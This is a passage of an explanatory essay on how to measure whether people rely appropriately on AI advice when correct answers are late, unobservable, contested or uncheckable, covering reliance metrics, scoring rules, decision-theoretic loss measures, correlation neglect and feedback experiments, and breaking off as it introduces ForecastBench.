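# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI where correct answers are unknown or contested

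## Appropriate reliance, and four ways the answer can be missing

A person relies appropriately on advice if she follows it when she has good reason to and otherwise keeps to her own judgment. Psychologists have studied appropriate reliance with human advisors since the 1990s. Studies in which the advisor is an AI system, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

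Most researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. To apply that definition, an evaluator needs an answer key, the set of answers she treats as correct. She has one for a diagnosis that a biopsy later confirms. But people also ask AI systems for forecasts, policy recommendations, moral advice and answers to unsolved research problems, and nobody has an answer key for those questions when the AI gives its advice.

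Reliance is a behaviour, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish reliance from trust, which they treat as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help in an uncertain situation. A client may distrust her bank's adviser and still conclude that following the advice is her best option. People also follow advice to save time or effort. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in an AI system and their tendency to adopt its verdicts, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants rated a conversational assistant as more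 likely to be mistaken than a bare one-line hint, yet more often abandoned their own answers in favour of the assistant's.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to study reliance on advice is the judge-advisor experiment. The "judge", who makes the decision, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, describe this as the typical procedure in laboratory research on advice, where the questions usually ask for a quantity and the advice usually comes from an anonymous stranger.

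*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a current version with AI advice. Participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted as a check that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

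The first answer is what makes the design work. If a doctor and a program both conclude that a patient has influenza, the doctor's final diagnosis matches the program's, but she may have ignored it entirely. Only where the two first disagreed does her final answer show whose judgment prevailed. The simplest measure is thus the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which she adopts the advisor's answer. For numbers and probabilities researchers use the weight of advice:

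weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advisor's answer − first answer)

Someone who puts the chance of an event at 40%, hears 80% from the advisor and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The design suits a single recommendation better than a long conversation. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's influence can build up over many turns, through framing and wording as well as direct suggestions, leaving no clear "before" and "after" to compare.

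Both measures show how far a person followed the advisor, but judging whether she followed it too far requires a standard. Over-reliance means following the advisor more than the standard calls for, and under-reliance means following it less. Advice researchers have sometimes used equal weighting as the standard. By that standard, someone under-relies if she gives an equally competent stranger's estimate a weight of 0.2 when plain averaging would do better. Research on AI advice nearly always uses correctness in each case as the standard.

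### Two measures built on the answer key

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) proposed splitting appropriate reliance into two dimensions, one for correct advice and one for incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues turned the proposal into formulas a year later.

Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the advisor's right answer ÷ all cases in which she was first wrong and the advisor right

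Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person held to her own right answer ÷ all cases in which she was first right and the advisor wrong

Both fractions run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would have sorted good advice from bad without a mistake. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When a question has more than two options, they also exclude cases where the person and the AI disagree and both are wrong. This could happen in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, where von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used the measures in a task with three possible diseases (common cold, influenza and dengue).

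Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together, as the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues shows. Two hundred participants each judged whether 16 reviews were genuine or fake. Crowd workers had written the fakes for an earlier research project, so the researchers had an unusually reliable answer key, and they chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. The researchers read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched in about 30% of the cases where they should have and about 28% of the cases where they should not have, so it fits at least as well to say that they seem to have been about equally stubborn whether the advice was good or bad. When the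 interface also highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87% while relative self-reliance barely changed (69.45%), which looks more like discernment.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the 22 studies, out of 729 results from two databases, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen an over-reliance rate, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight an under-reliance rate. Twenty used the two-step design, in which participants give a first answer before seeing the advice, and twenty recruited people without special expertise in the task.

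Studies define the same terms differently. If a person and an advisor are both wrong and the person stays wrong, this is over-reliance on what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, but the formulas above exclude it. The tasks are more uniform. They include sorting bird photographs, solving mazes and judging loan applications, and nearly all have a fixed set of options and a fixed answer key. The review describes advice from generative AI, which often has no fixed right answer, as highly underexplored.

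How appropriate a person's reliance appears depends heavily on the answer key. Suppose a person and her advisor initially disagreed on 100 two-option questions. According to the key, the advisor was right on 60 and she was right on 40.

| | Advisor right, person wrong | Person right, advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She switched | 45 | 16 |
| She held | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Her relative AI reliance is 45/60 = 0.75 and her relative self-reliance 24/40 = 0.60. (The over-reliance rate depends on the denominator. She switched wrongly in 16 of the 40 cases where she had been right, or 40%, but Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all disagreements, which yields 16%.)

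Suppose the key was wrong on 10 of the 45 questions where she switched to the supposedly right answer. With only two options, this means she was right at first and the advisor misled her. Those 10 cases move from the left column to the right column. Relative AI reliance becomes 35/50 = 0.70, and relative self-reliance falls to 24/50 = 0.48. She appeared to switch 35 percentage points more often for good advice than for bad, but the true difference is 18 points.

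Mistakes in the key can also make her look like a worse judge of advice than she is. If the 10 mistakes had fallen among the 15 cases where she held, the corrected figures would be 45/50 = 0.90 and 34/50 = 0.68. The original figures of 0.75 and 0.60 can't distinguish the two situations. The first is more worrying because an advisor and a key can share a mistake, for instance if both draw on the same outdated textbook. Scoring by that key then counts people as relying appropriately if the advisor talks them into the mistake, and as under-relying if they resist it.

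Even with a perfect answer key, a person who follows a good advisor on the one occasion it errs fails this standard, although she may have had no way to notice the error. A definition based on expected payoff is less demanding because it assesses how she uses advice by what she could know at the time.

### Scoring probabilities

Much advice on uncertain matters comes as a probability, and a probability of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. A scoring rule therefore grades forecasters with a formula that combines the stated probability with the outcome. The best-known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and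 0.49 if it does not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she really believes. The proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability she believes and p the one she reports. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report, and (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. If she believes 0.7 and reports it, her expected score is 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

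Some natural-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that difference. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward overconfidence.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99% to an event that fails to occur gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score rises to 6.9. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite log score.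 The choice between the two rules depends on how much worse it is to call something "practically impossible" than "very unlikely" when it then happens.

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes a large set of forecasts, and even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless for making decisions. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. This forecaster averages 0.09 and does help with that decision, because the forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

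Scoring rules extend the judge-advisor experiment to probabilities by letting an evaluator score a person's forecast before and after the advice. In the earlier example, a person moved from 40% to 60% on hearing 80%. Her Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16 if the event happens and worsens from 0.16 to 0.36 if it doesn't. In expectation the move helped her if the true chance was above one half, but a single outcome is weak evidence of that, so the evaluator needs many such cases with known outcomes.

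### Four kinds of missing answer

**The answer comes late.** A finance ministry asks an advisor how likely a recession is within two years. The question will eventually have an official answer, and forecasters call its arrival the question's resolution. Until then, every cell of the table above stays empty. The Brier score works as usual after resolution, so this is the mildest of the four problems. But by then the ministry has set its budget and may have replaced the advisor with a newer model. Personal advice can involve a similar but shorter wait. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking outcomes days or weeks after people ask for advice or help with planning.

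**The answer can never be observed.** A city council asks whether a congestion charge would reduce traffic. The advisor predicts a fall of 15%, but the council votes the charge down. The city can count its traffic without the charge, but no one can ever observe what the traffic would have been with it. If the council had adopted the charge, the traffic without it would have been unobservable instead. An evaluator can look for a proxy outcome, a recorded result that stands in for the one she cares about, such as traffic in a similar city that did adopt a charge. She then has to defend her choice of proxy as well as the score.

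**The answer is contested.** A man asks whether he should move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her wishes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer, and thoughtful people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what the son should do. An evaluator could write an answer key from the majority view, but would then be measuring agreement with the majority. Suppose the 100 questions in the worked example are moral ones, and a second group of judges rejects the first group's key on every question. Relative AI reliance then falls from 0.75 to 16/40 = 0.40, and relative self-reliance falls from 0.60 to 15/60 = 0.25. The person's behavior is the same, but someone who seemed fairly discerning under the first key now seems to follow bad advice more readily than good.

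**The answer exists, but nobody available can check it.** A mathematician asks an advisor whether a conjecture holds and receives a two-hundred-page argument, with no formal version that a program could check. The conjecture is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, which distinguishes this case from a moral dispute. But neither she nor any colleague she can reach can tell whether the argument works. Asking more people helps only if some of them can follow it, and experts who can't may agree with one another only because the text reads well. A shorter proof or a counterexample could also settle the question at any time.

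A single piece of advice can involve more than one of these problems. A recommendation to raise the retirement age may rest on an employment forecast, which can eventually be checked against official figures, and on a comparison with what would happen if the age stayed the same, which nobody will observe. It also involves a judgment about what younger and older generations owe each other. Someone might be right to rely on the advisor's employment forecast and wrong to adopt its view of fairness, so an evaluator who gives the whole recommendation one score will miss the difference.

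## A standard of good reliance that needs no answer to the single case

Following advice can be the right decision even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose that in the spring an analyst at a finance ministry expects inflation to end the year above 3%, while her AI advisor forecasts that it will end below. On past questions of this kind where the two disagreed, the advisor was right four times in five. She adopts its forecast, but a war pushes up oil prices in the autumn and inflation ends the year at 4%. Adopting the forecast was still the right decision, given the advisor's record.

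A person may pick whichever answer is more likely to be right, her own or a model's, and still be wrong. If she switched to the model's answer, a measure that counts wrong switches after the event would record over-reliance. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, object to such measures where chance affects the outcome, and conclude that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for the limited information the person had at the time.

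The same reasoning applies to trusting advice less. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers a panel of 14 AI advisors that answer independently and are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6. Someone who relies less on the majority after seeing that narrow split is reading the evidence correctly, even when the majority turns out to be right.

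In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure that evaluators can calculate. They started from a puzzle in published experiments. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers score the decisions by correctness, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much. The correctness score combines how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it, and Guo and colleagues separate the two.

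### How the standard works

Suppose the analyst makes many yes-or-no forecasts in a judge-advisor experiment, earning 1 point if her final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As before, we count only the cases where her initial answer differs from the advisor's, so exactly one of the two is right. Half of these cases concern economic figures, and the advisor is right in 80% of them. The other half concern political decisions, such as whether parliament will pass a budget by a certain date, and the advisor is right in 30% of those.

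Her reliance level is her switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which she adopts the advisor's answer. To judge it, Guo and colleagues compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often each side is right on each kind of question. This decision-maker sees everything the analyst can see at the time, including the question, both answers and any explanation, but doesn't know the correct answer to any question. Three simple policies would score as follows:

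Never following the advisor: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

Always following the advisor: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Following it on economic questions only: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75

The rational baseline, here 0.55, is the best score available to someone who must treat all disagreements alike, either always following the advisor or never doing so. The rational benchmark, here 0.75, is the best score available to someone who can choose case by case. The gap of 0.20 is the most that choosing case by case can add. The rational decision-maker follows the advisor in half of the disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%. A higher rate is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance.

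Now suppose the analyst follows the advisor in 70% of disagreements, picked without regard to the kind of question. She scores 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52, slightly less than if she had simply always followed it. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that anyone could reach at her reliance level. A rational decision-maker forced to follow the advisor 70% of the time would follow it on all the economic questions (50% of the total) and on as few political ones as possible (20%), and would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.67. This figure splits her shortfall in two:

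Reliance loss = (0.75 − 0.67) ÷ 0.20 = 0.40

Discrimination loss = (0.67 − 0.52) ÷ 0.20 = 0.75

Reliance loss is what she loses by following the advisor too often, and discrimination loss is what she loses by following it in the wrong cases. Together they come to 1.15. A total above 1 means she did worse than the baseline.

What the ministry should do depends on the kind of loss. A warning that she trusts the advisor too much might bring her reliance level down to the appropriate 50%. But if she still picked her cases at random, her score would fall from 0.52 to 0.50, because she would be giving up good advice along with bad. She needs to learn that the advisor is much better on economic questions than on political ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an intervention aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other too.

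Even the rational decision-maker would score below 1 on the measures based on an answer key. In 100 disagreements, the advisor would be right 55 times and she would follow it in 40 of those cases, so her relative AI reliance would be 0.73. She would be right in the other 45 and keep her own answer in 35 of them, so her relative self-reliance would be 0.78. She could not raise either figure without lowering the other unless she had information that nobody had at the time.

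Scoring by payoff also shows when deviating from the "appropriate" level of reliance is harmless. If the analyst and the advisor were both guessing, every level would earn the same score. Payoffs can also count some errors more heavily than others. If failing to prepare for a recession is five times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, the analyst should act on the advisor's recession warning even if it has only a 30% chance of being right.

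The comparison assumes that the rational decision-maker knows the 80% and 30% rates, which the analyst may never have heard. If she hasn't, her losses show how much she could gain from better information or judgment, but not that she was careless. An evaluator who wants to assess her judgment alone should tell her the rates before the test. If she still chooses badly, she may be misjudging which kind of question she faces, or she may value the outcomes differently from the evaluator.

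### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that deciding case by case whether to follow it could hardly improve on always following it. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together could outperform the AI alone. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy rate had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap explaining its verdict, but a smaller discrimination loss. Knowing the accuracy rate apparently helped them tell when to follow the AI.

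Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided such an imbalance by using an AI about as accurate as the participants, who answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. An explanation that shows where the AI tends to fail might therefore help them a good deal, while one that makes them generally more cautious would do little.

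Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction at once. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, as judge-advisor experiments do, therefore seems to change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's answer before forming their own, so such experiments may make everyday reliance look better than it is.

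All three experiments had answer keys, which Guo and colleagues used to estimate how often each side was right. To do this, they had to decide which cases to treat as alike. Every hotel review is different, and a decision-maker who knew the success rate for each one would know the answers, so the benchmark would again rely on hindsight. They treat the score calculated this way as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they sort similar cases into clusters, estimate a rate for each cluster, and check on held-out data that the clusters are not too fine. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that the clustered version supports the same conclusions. An evaluator without individual answers can only use the clustered version.

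*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups can also be too coarse. The researchers used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. They built a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on repeated attempts at the question. With GPT-4o as the advisor, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70%. The rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. Part of that gap exists because the workers didn't know the AI's success rates.

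With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues explain that the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only two numbers. When people beat a supposedly optimal policy, the most likely reason is that they have information the evaluator left out.

### When experts dispute the rates

The analyst's case did not require the answer to any particular question, but it did depend on the 80% and the 30%. Suppose the ministry took the 30% from questions about the last parliament. The developers reply that they have since updated the advisor, and that it was right on 60% of a set of more recent political disagreements. The ministry answers that those questions were easier.

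If the developers are right, the best policy is to always follow the advisor, which scores 0.70. The analyst's 70% is then below the appropriate 100%, so the same choices that counted as over-reliance now count as under-reliance. The baseline and the benchmark are also equal, because choosing case by case adds nothing. The table gives the losses in points because dividing by the difference between the two would mean dividing by zero. The middle row shows the rate at which the verdict changes.

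| Advisor's accuracy on political questions | Appropriate reliance level | Best score | Best score at 70% reliance | Her score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 50% | Anything from 50% to 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

It is better to report the result under each rival estimate, along with the point at which the verdict changes, than to use the midpoint of 45%. The midpoint would give mild over-reliance with a loss of 0.02, which matches neither side's view and hides their disagreement. Liu and colleagues describe a practice similar to reporting each result in causal research, where sensitivity analysis estimates the range of conclusions the data can support when decisions may have depended on unrecorded facts.

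Comparing the estimates can also show which conclusions don't depend on the dispute. The analyst now follows the advisor on only 70% of economic questions. If she followed it on all of them and changed nothing else, she would gain 0.09 whoever is right about the political questions, so the ministry could advise her to do that today.

### How far to move a number

Guo and colleagues restrict their framework to a choice between two answers. A person estimating a quantity or a probability can also combine her own estimate with the advisor's, using a weight of advice between 0 (only her own) and 1 (only the advisor's). The right weight depends on how large each side's errors usually are and whether the two tend to err together.

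Let h be the standard deviation of the person's errors, a that of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. Assume that neither side is systematically too high or too low. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's, and its expected square is

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

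−2(1 − w)h² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)rha = 0

and therefore

best w = (h² − rha) ÷ (h² + a² − 2rha)

Suppose the analyst's estimates of the probability of a recession have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the best-informed figure, and the AI's have a standard deviation of 0.1. If their errors are independent, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 0.03 ÷ 0.03 = 1.0, so she should adopt the AI's estimate.

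Suppose each estimate is an average of equally informative reports, four for the AI and one for the analyst. If the analyst's report is one the AI lacks, the AI has four of the five reports, so its estimate should get a weight of 0.8. If her report is one of the AI's four, the AI's estimate already includes it, and hers adds nothing. In that case the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of exactly 0.5.

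People with the same average weight can behave differently from case to case. With independent errors, someone who always moves 80% of the way to the AI's figure has an expected squared error of 0.008. Someone who adopts the AI's figure four times in five at random, and otherwise ignores it, also has an average weight of 0.8, but her expected squared error is 0.016. Adopting the AI's figure every time would reduce it to 0.010.

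The weight is also hard to interpret when the gap between a person's first answer and the advice is small. If she first answers 50, hears 51 and settles on 53, her weight is 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment with 69 participants, fits a single weight to all the rounds at once, so that rounds with a tiny gap have almost no influence. As a check, it also calculates weights only from rounds with a gap of at least five units and cuts them off at 0 and 1. This cut-off gives anyone who moves past the advice the same weight as someone who adopts it exactly.

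The correlation may be as hard to agree on as the accuracy rates were. An analyst who gives the AI a weight of 0.9 over-relies if her errors and the AI's are independent, and under-relies if they correlate at 0.5. Her expected squared error is 0.0085 in the first case, where the best possible is 0.0080, and 0.0103 in the second, where the best possible is 0.0100. The verdict changes, but the loss from using the wrong weight is small in both cases, which is a good reason to report the loss as well as the verdict.

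### Counting the same evidence twice

People often overlook that they and their advisor have drawn on the same evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. If an analyst has read one of the four reports the AI used, the best weight for her to give the AI is 1.0. If she treats her report as independent evidence, she counts it twice, gives the AI a weight of only 0.8, and appears to under-rely. If she had read all four reports and the AI only one of them, the best weight would be 0, but the same mistake would lead her to give it 0.2 and appear to over-rely. A reliance score alone can't show that both errors have the same cause.

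Correlation neglect can make accurate advice harmful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who combines background knowledge with her own evidence and the AI's, and wrongly treats the two sets of evidence as independent. If she already has less than half of the AI's evidence, its advice always improves her estimate on average. If she already has more than half, advice from a weak AI makes her estimate worse.

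In one example, her background knowledge and her own evidence each have a precision of 1 (1 divided by the variance), the AI's evidence has a precision of 0.5, and she already holds three quarters of the AI's evidence. Her expected squared error is 0.50 without the advice. Using the advice perfectly would reduce it to 0.49, but correlation neglect raises it to 0.52. If she neglects the correlation, the advice helps her only if the AI's precision exceeds 1.

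Radiologists appear to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

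The ChatBench workers differed in part. Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but reject the idea that they completely ignored its overlap with their own. It is unclear how far the workers allowed for the overlap, because there was little of it: about 20% of the AI's evidence in mathematics, 4% in physics and almost none in moral reasoning. With the strong model, low trust did more harm than mishandling the overlap. But in Kong and colleagues' theory, low trust can also protect people who count shared evidence twice, because giving the AI's evidence little weight makes the double counting less harmful. Encouraging such people to trust a weak advisor more could then make their judgments worse.

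### When a badly calibrated display teaches better

To decide whether to follow an advisor, people also need to judge how likely they are to be right themselves. They often overestimate this, and a recent experiment suggests that an advisor can change their overconfidence in an unexpected way.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a study of 300 novices who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type of immature cell associated with cancer. They first made 100 judgments, learning the correct answer after each. They then made another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged new images without help. The AI was about 94% accurate in every group, but the groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for a model that accurate. A second saw well-calibrated and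 therefore much more confident probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category.

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' barely changed. Classification accuracy rose by roughly three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices seem to have learned to be less certain in general rather than to recognise which cells were difficult. They had started out overconfident, and a highly confident AI gave them no example of caution, even though its confidence was justified.

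The study measured unaided judgment, so it doesn't show that these novices would rely on an AI more appropriately, and it covered only one task in one session. But it complicates the test of an advisor's display, because the probabilities that best describe the AI's accuracy may not be the ones that best prepare people to judge without it. The study proposes that the accurate probabilities stay available and that designers openly label any version they have adjusted for teaching.

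### Where the rates could come from

Estimating how often an advisor is right about policies or unsolved research questions is difficult when nobody can check its answers. It is still easier than finding the answer to a single question, because the evaluator can use the advisor's record on other questions and often needs only a rough figure. In the analyst's case, the evaluator only needs to know whether the advisor is right more or less than half the time on political questions.

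The most direct source is a set of similar questions that already have answers. For a forecast of next year's budget vote, these might be past votes whose results the advisor has not seen. This approach depends on how similar the questions are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows why an average over many questions can mislead. In the model, an AI has reliable knowledge at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps.

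Gans compares this to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long one, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 metres. In the same way, a user whose questions fall evenly across a subject will meet the AI's weak areas more often than a simple average over gaps would suggest. Adding knowledge points shrinks all the gaps but doesn't make them more even. Users can learn where the weak areas are, because performance on one question helps predict performance on similar ones, but Gans finds that this learning is slow when questions differ in many ways. An evaluator should therefore match past questions closely to the new ones, and treat the results from different choices of "similar" questions as competing estimates.

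Other judges, human or artificial, can supply estimates as well, provided the evaluator allows for errors they share.

An evaluator who has kept each person's first answer, the advice and the final answer can correct the estimated losses as new evidence arrives, without repeating the experiment. She doesn't need every question to be settled. Twenty settled political disagreements would give the advisor's success rate with a standard error of about 10 or 11 percentage points, which would usually be enough to tell 30% from 60%. But the settled questions have to resemble the rest. Budget votes that parliament decides quickly may be easier than the other questions, so the advisor's record on them could overstate its overall success rate.

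On contested moral questions, groups with different values may arrive at different success rates for the same advisor. The evaluator can still calculate the losses under each set of rates, but she can't determine which set to use by collecting more data.

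## Forecasts whose outcomes come late

An analyst who asks an AI advisor how likely a recession is within two years may have to wait the full two years to find out whether she should have believed the answer. In the meantime, she keeps consulting the advisor on other questions. Recent experiments suggest that people learn how good an advisor is mainly from seeing outcomes rather than simply from using it.

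### What people learn without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. The advisor established a track record in the first four conversations. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer every time, an unhelpful one for the wrong answer every time, and a mixed one for the right answer half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the advisor's answer.

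| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 offers the cleanest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, whereas experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times. They also made persuasion harder by using a final question that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer, whatever its record. With feedback, 67% of participants followed an AI that had been helpful and 21% followed one that had been unhelpful. Without feedback, 48% followed the AI that had been wrong every time and 38% followed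 the one that had been right every time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In experiment 3, people who had seen feedback showing that their advisor was good did worst against the answer key, because everyone who switched answers in the final conversation switched to a wrong one. But following the AI was defensible given what they knew, since they had just seen it answer four out of four questions correctly, including two on which they had been confidently wrong. People without feedback did not have this justification and could not have gained it, because they could not tell the two advisors apart by their records.

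Participants tended to trust the AI from the start and to lose trust only when they saw it make mistakes. In experiment 1, participants followed an unhelpful AI in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In experiment 2, where participants never saw the right answers, this share did not change systematically. They did rate the unhelpful AI as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally in the end. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which an AI gave "over 21" or "under 21" recommendations about images, also found no learning overall when participants received no feedback.

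Jones and colleagues compared immediate feedback with none, and a two-year forecast falls between the two. Until the outcome arrives, the analyst is in the same position as the participants without feedback. When it arrives, she learns less from it than she would from the right answer to a quiz question. If the advisor gave a recession a 30% chance and one happens, the advisor may have been badly wrong or merely unlucky. Forecasts have one advantage over two-option questions. In older studies with human advisors, people sometimes recognised poor advisors without any feedback, and Jones and colleagues suggest that numerical estimates helped because a wildly implausible number reveals a poor advisor. People would soon stop listening to an advisor that put next year's inflation at 40%, but not to one that said 4% when the best estimate was 2.5%.

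Since users can't build up a reliable record of their own in time, somebody else has to compile one for them.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing public test of AI forecasters. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it is the only such test that compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The test uses two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from series such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

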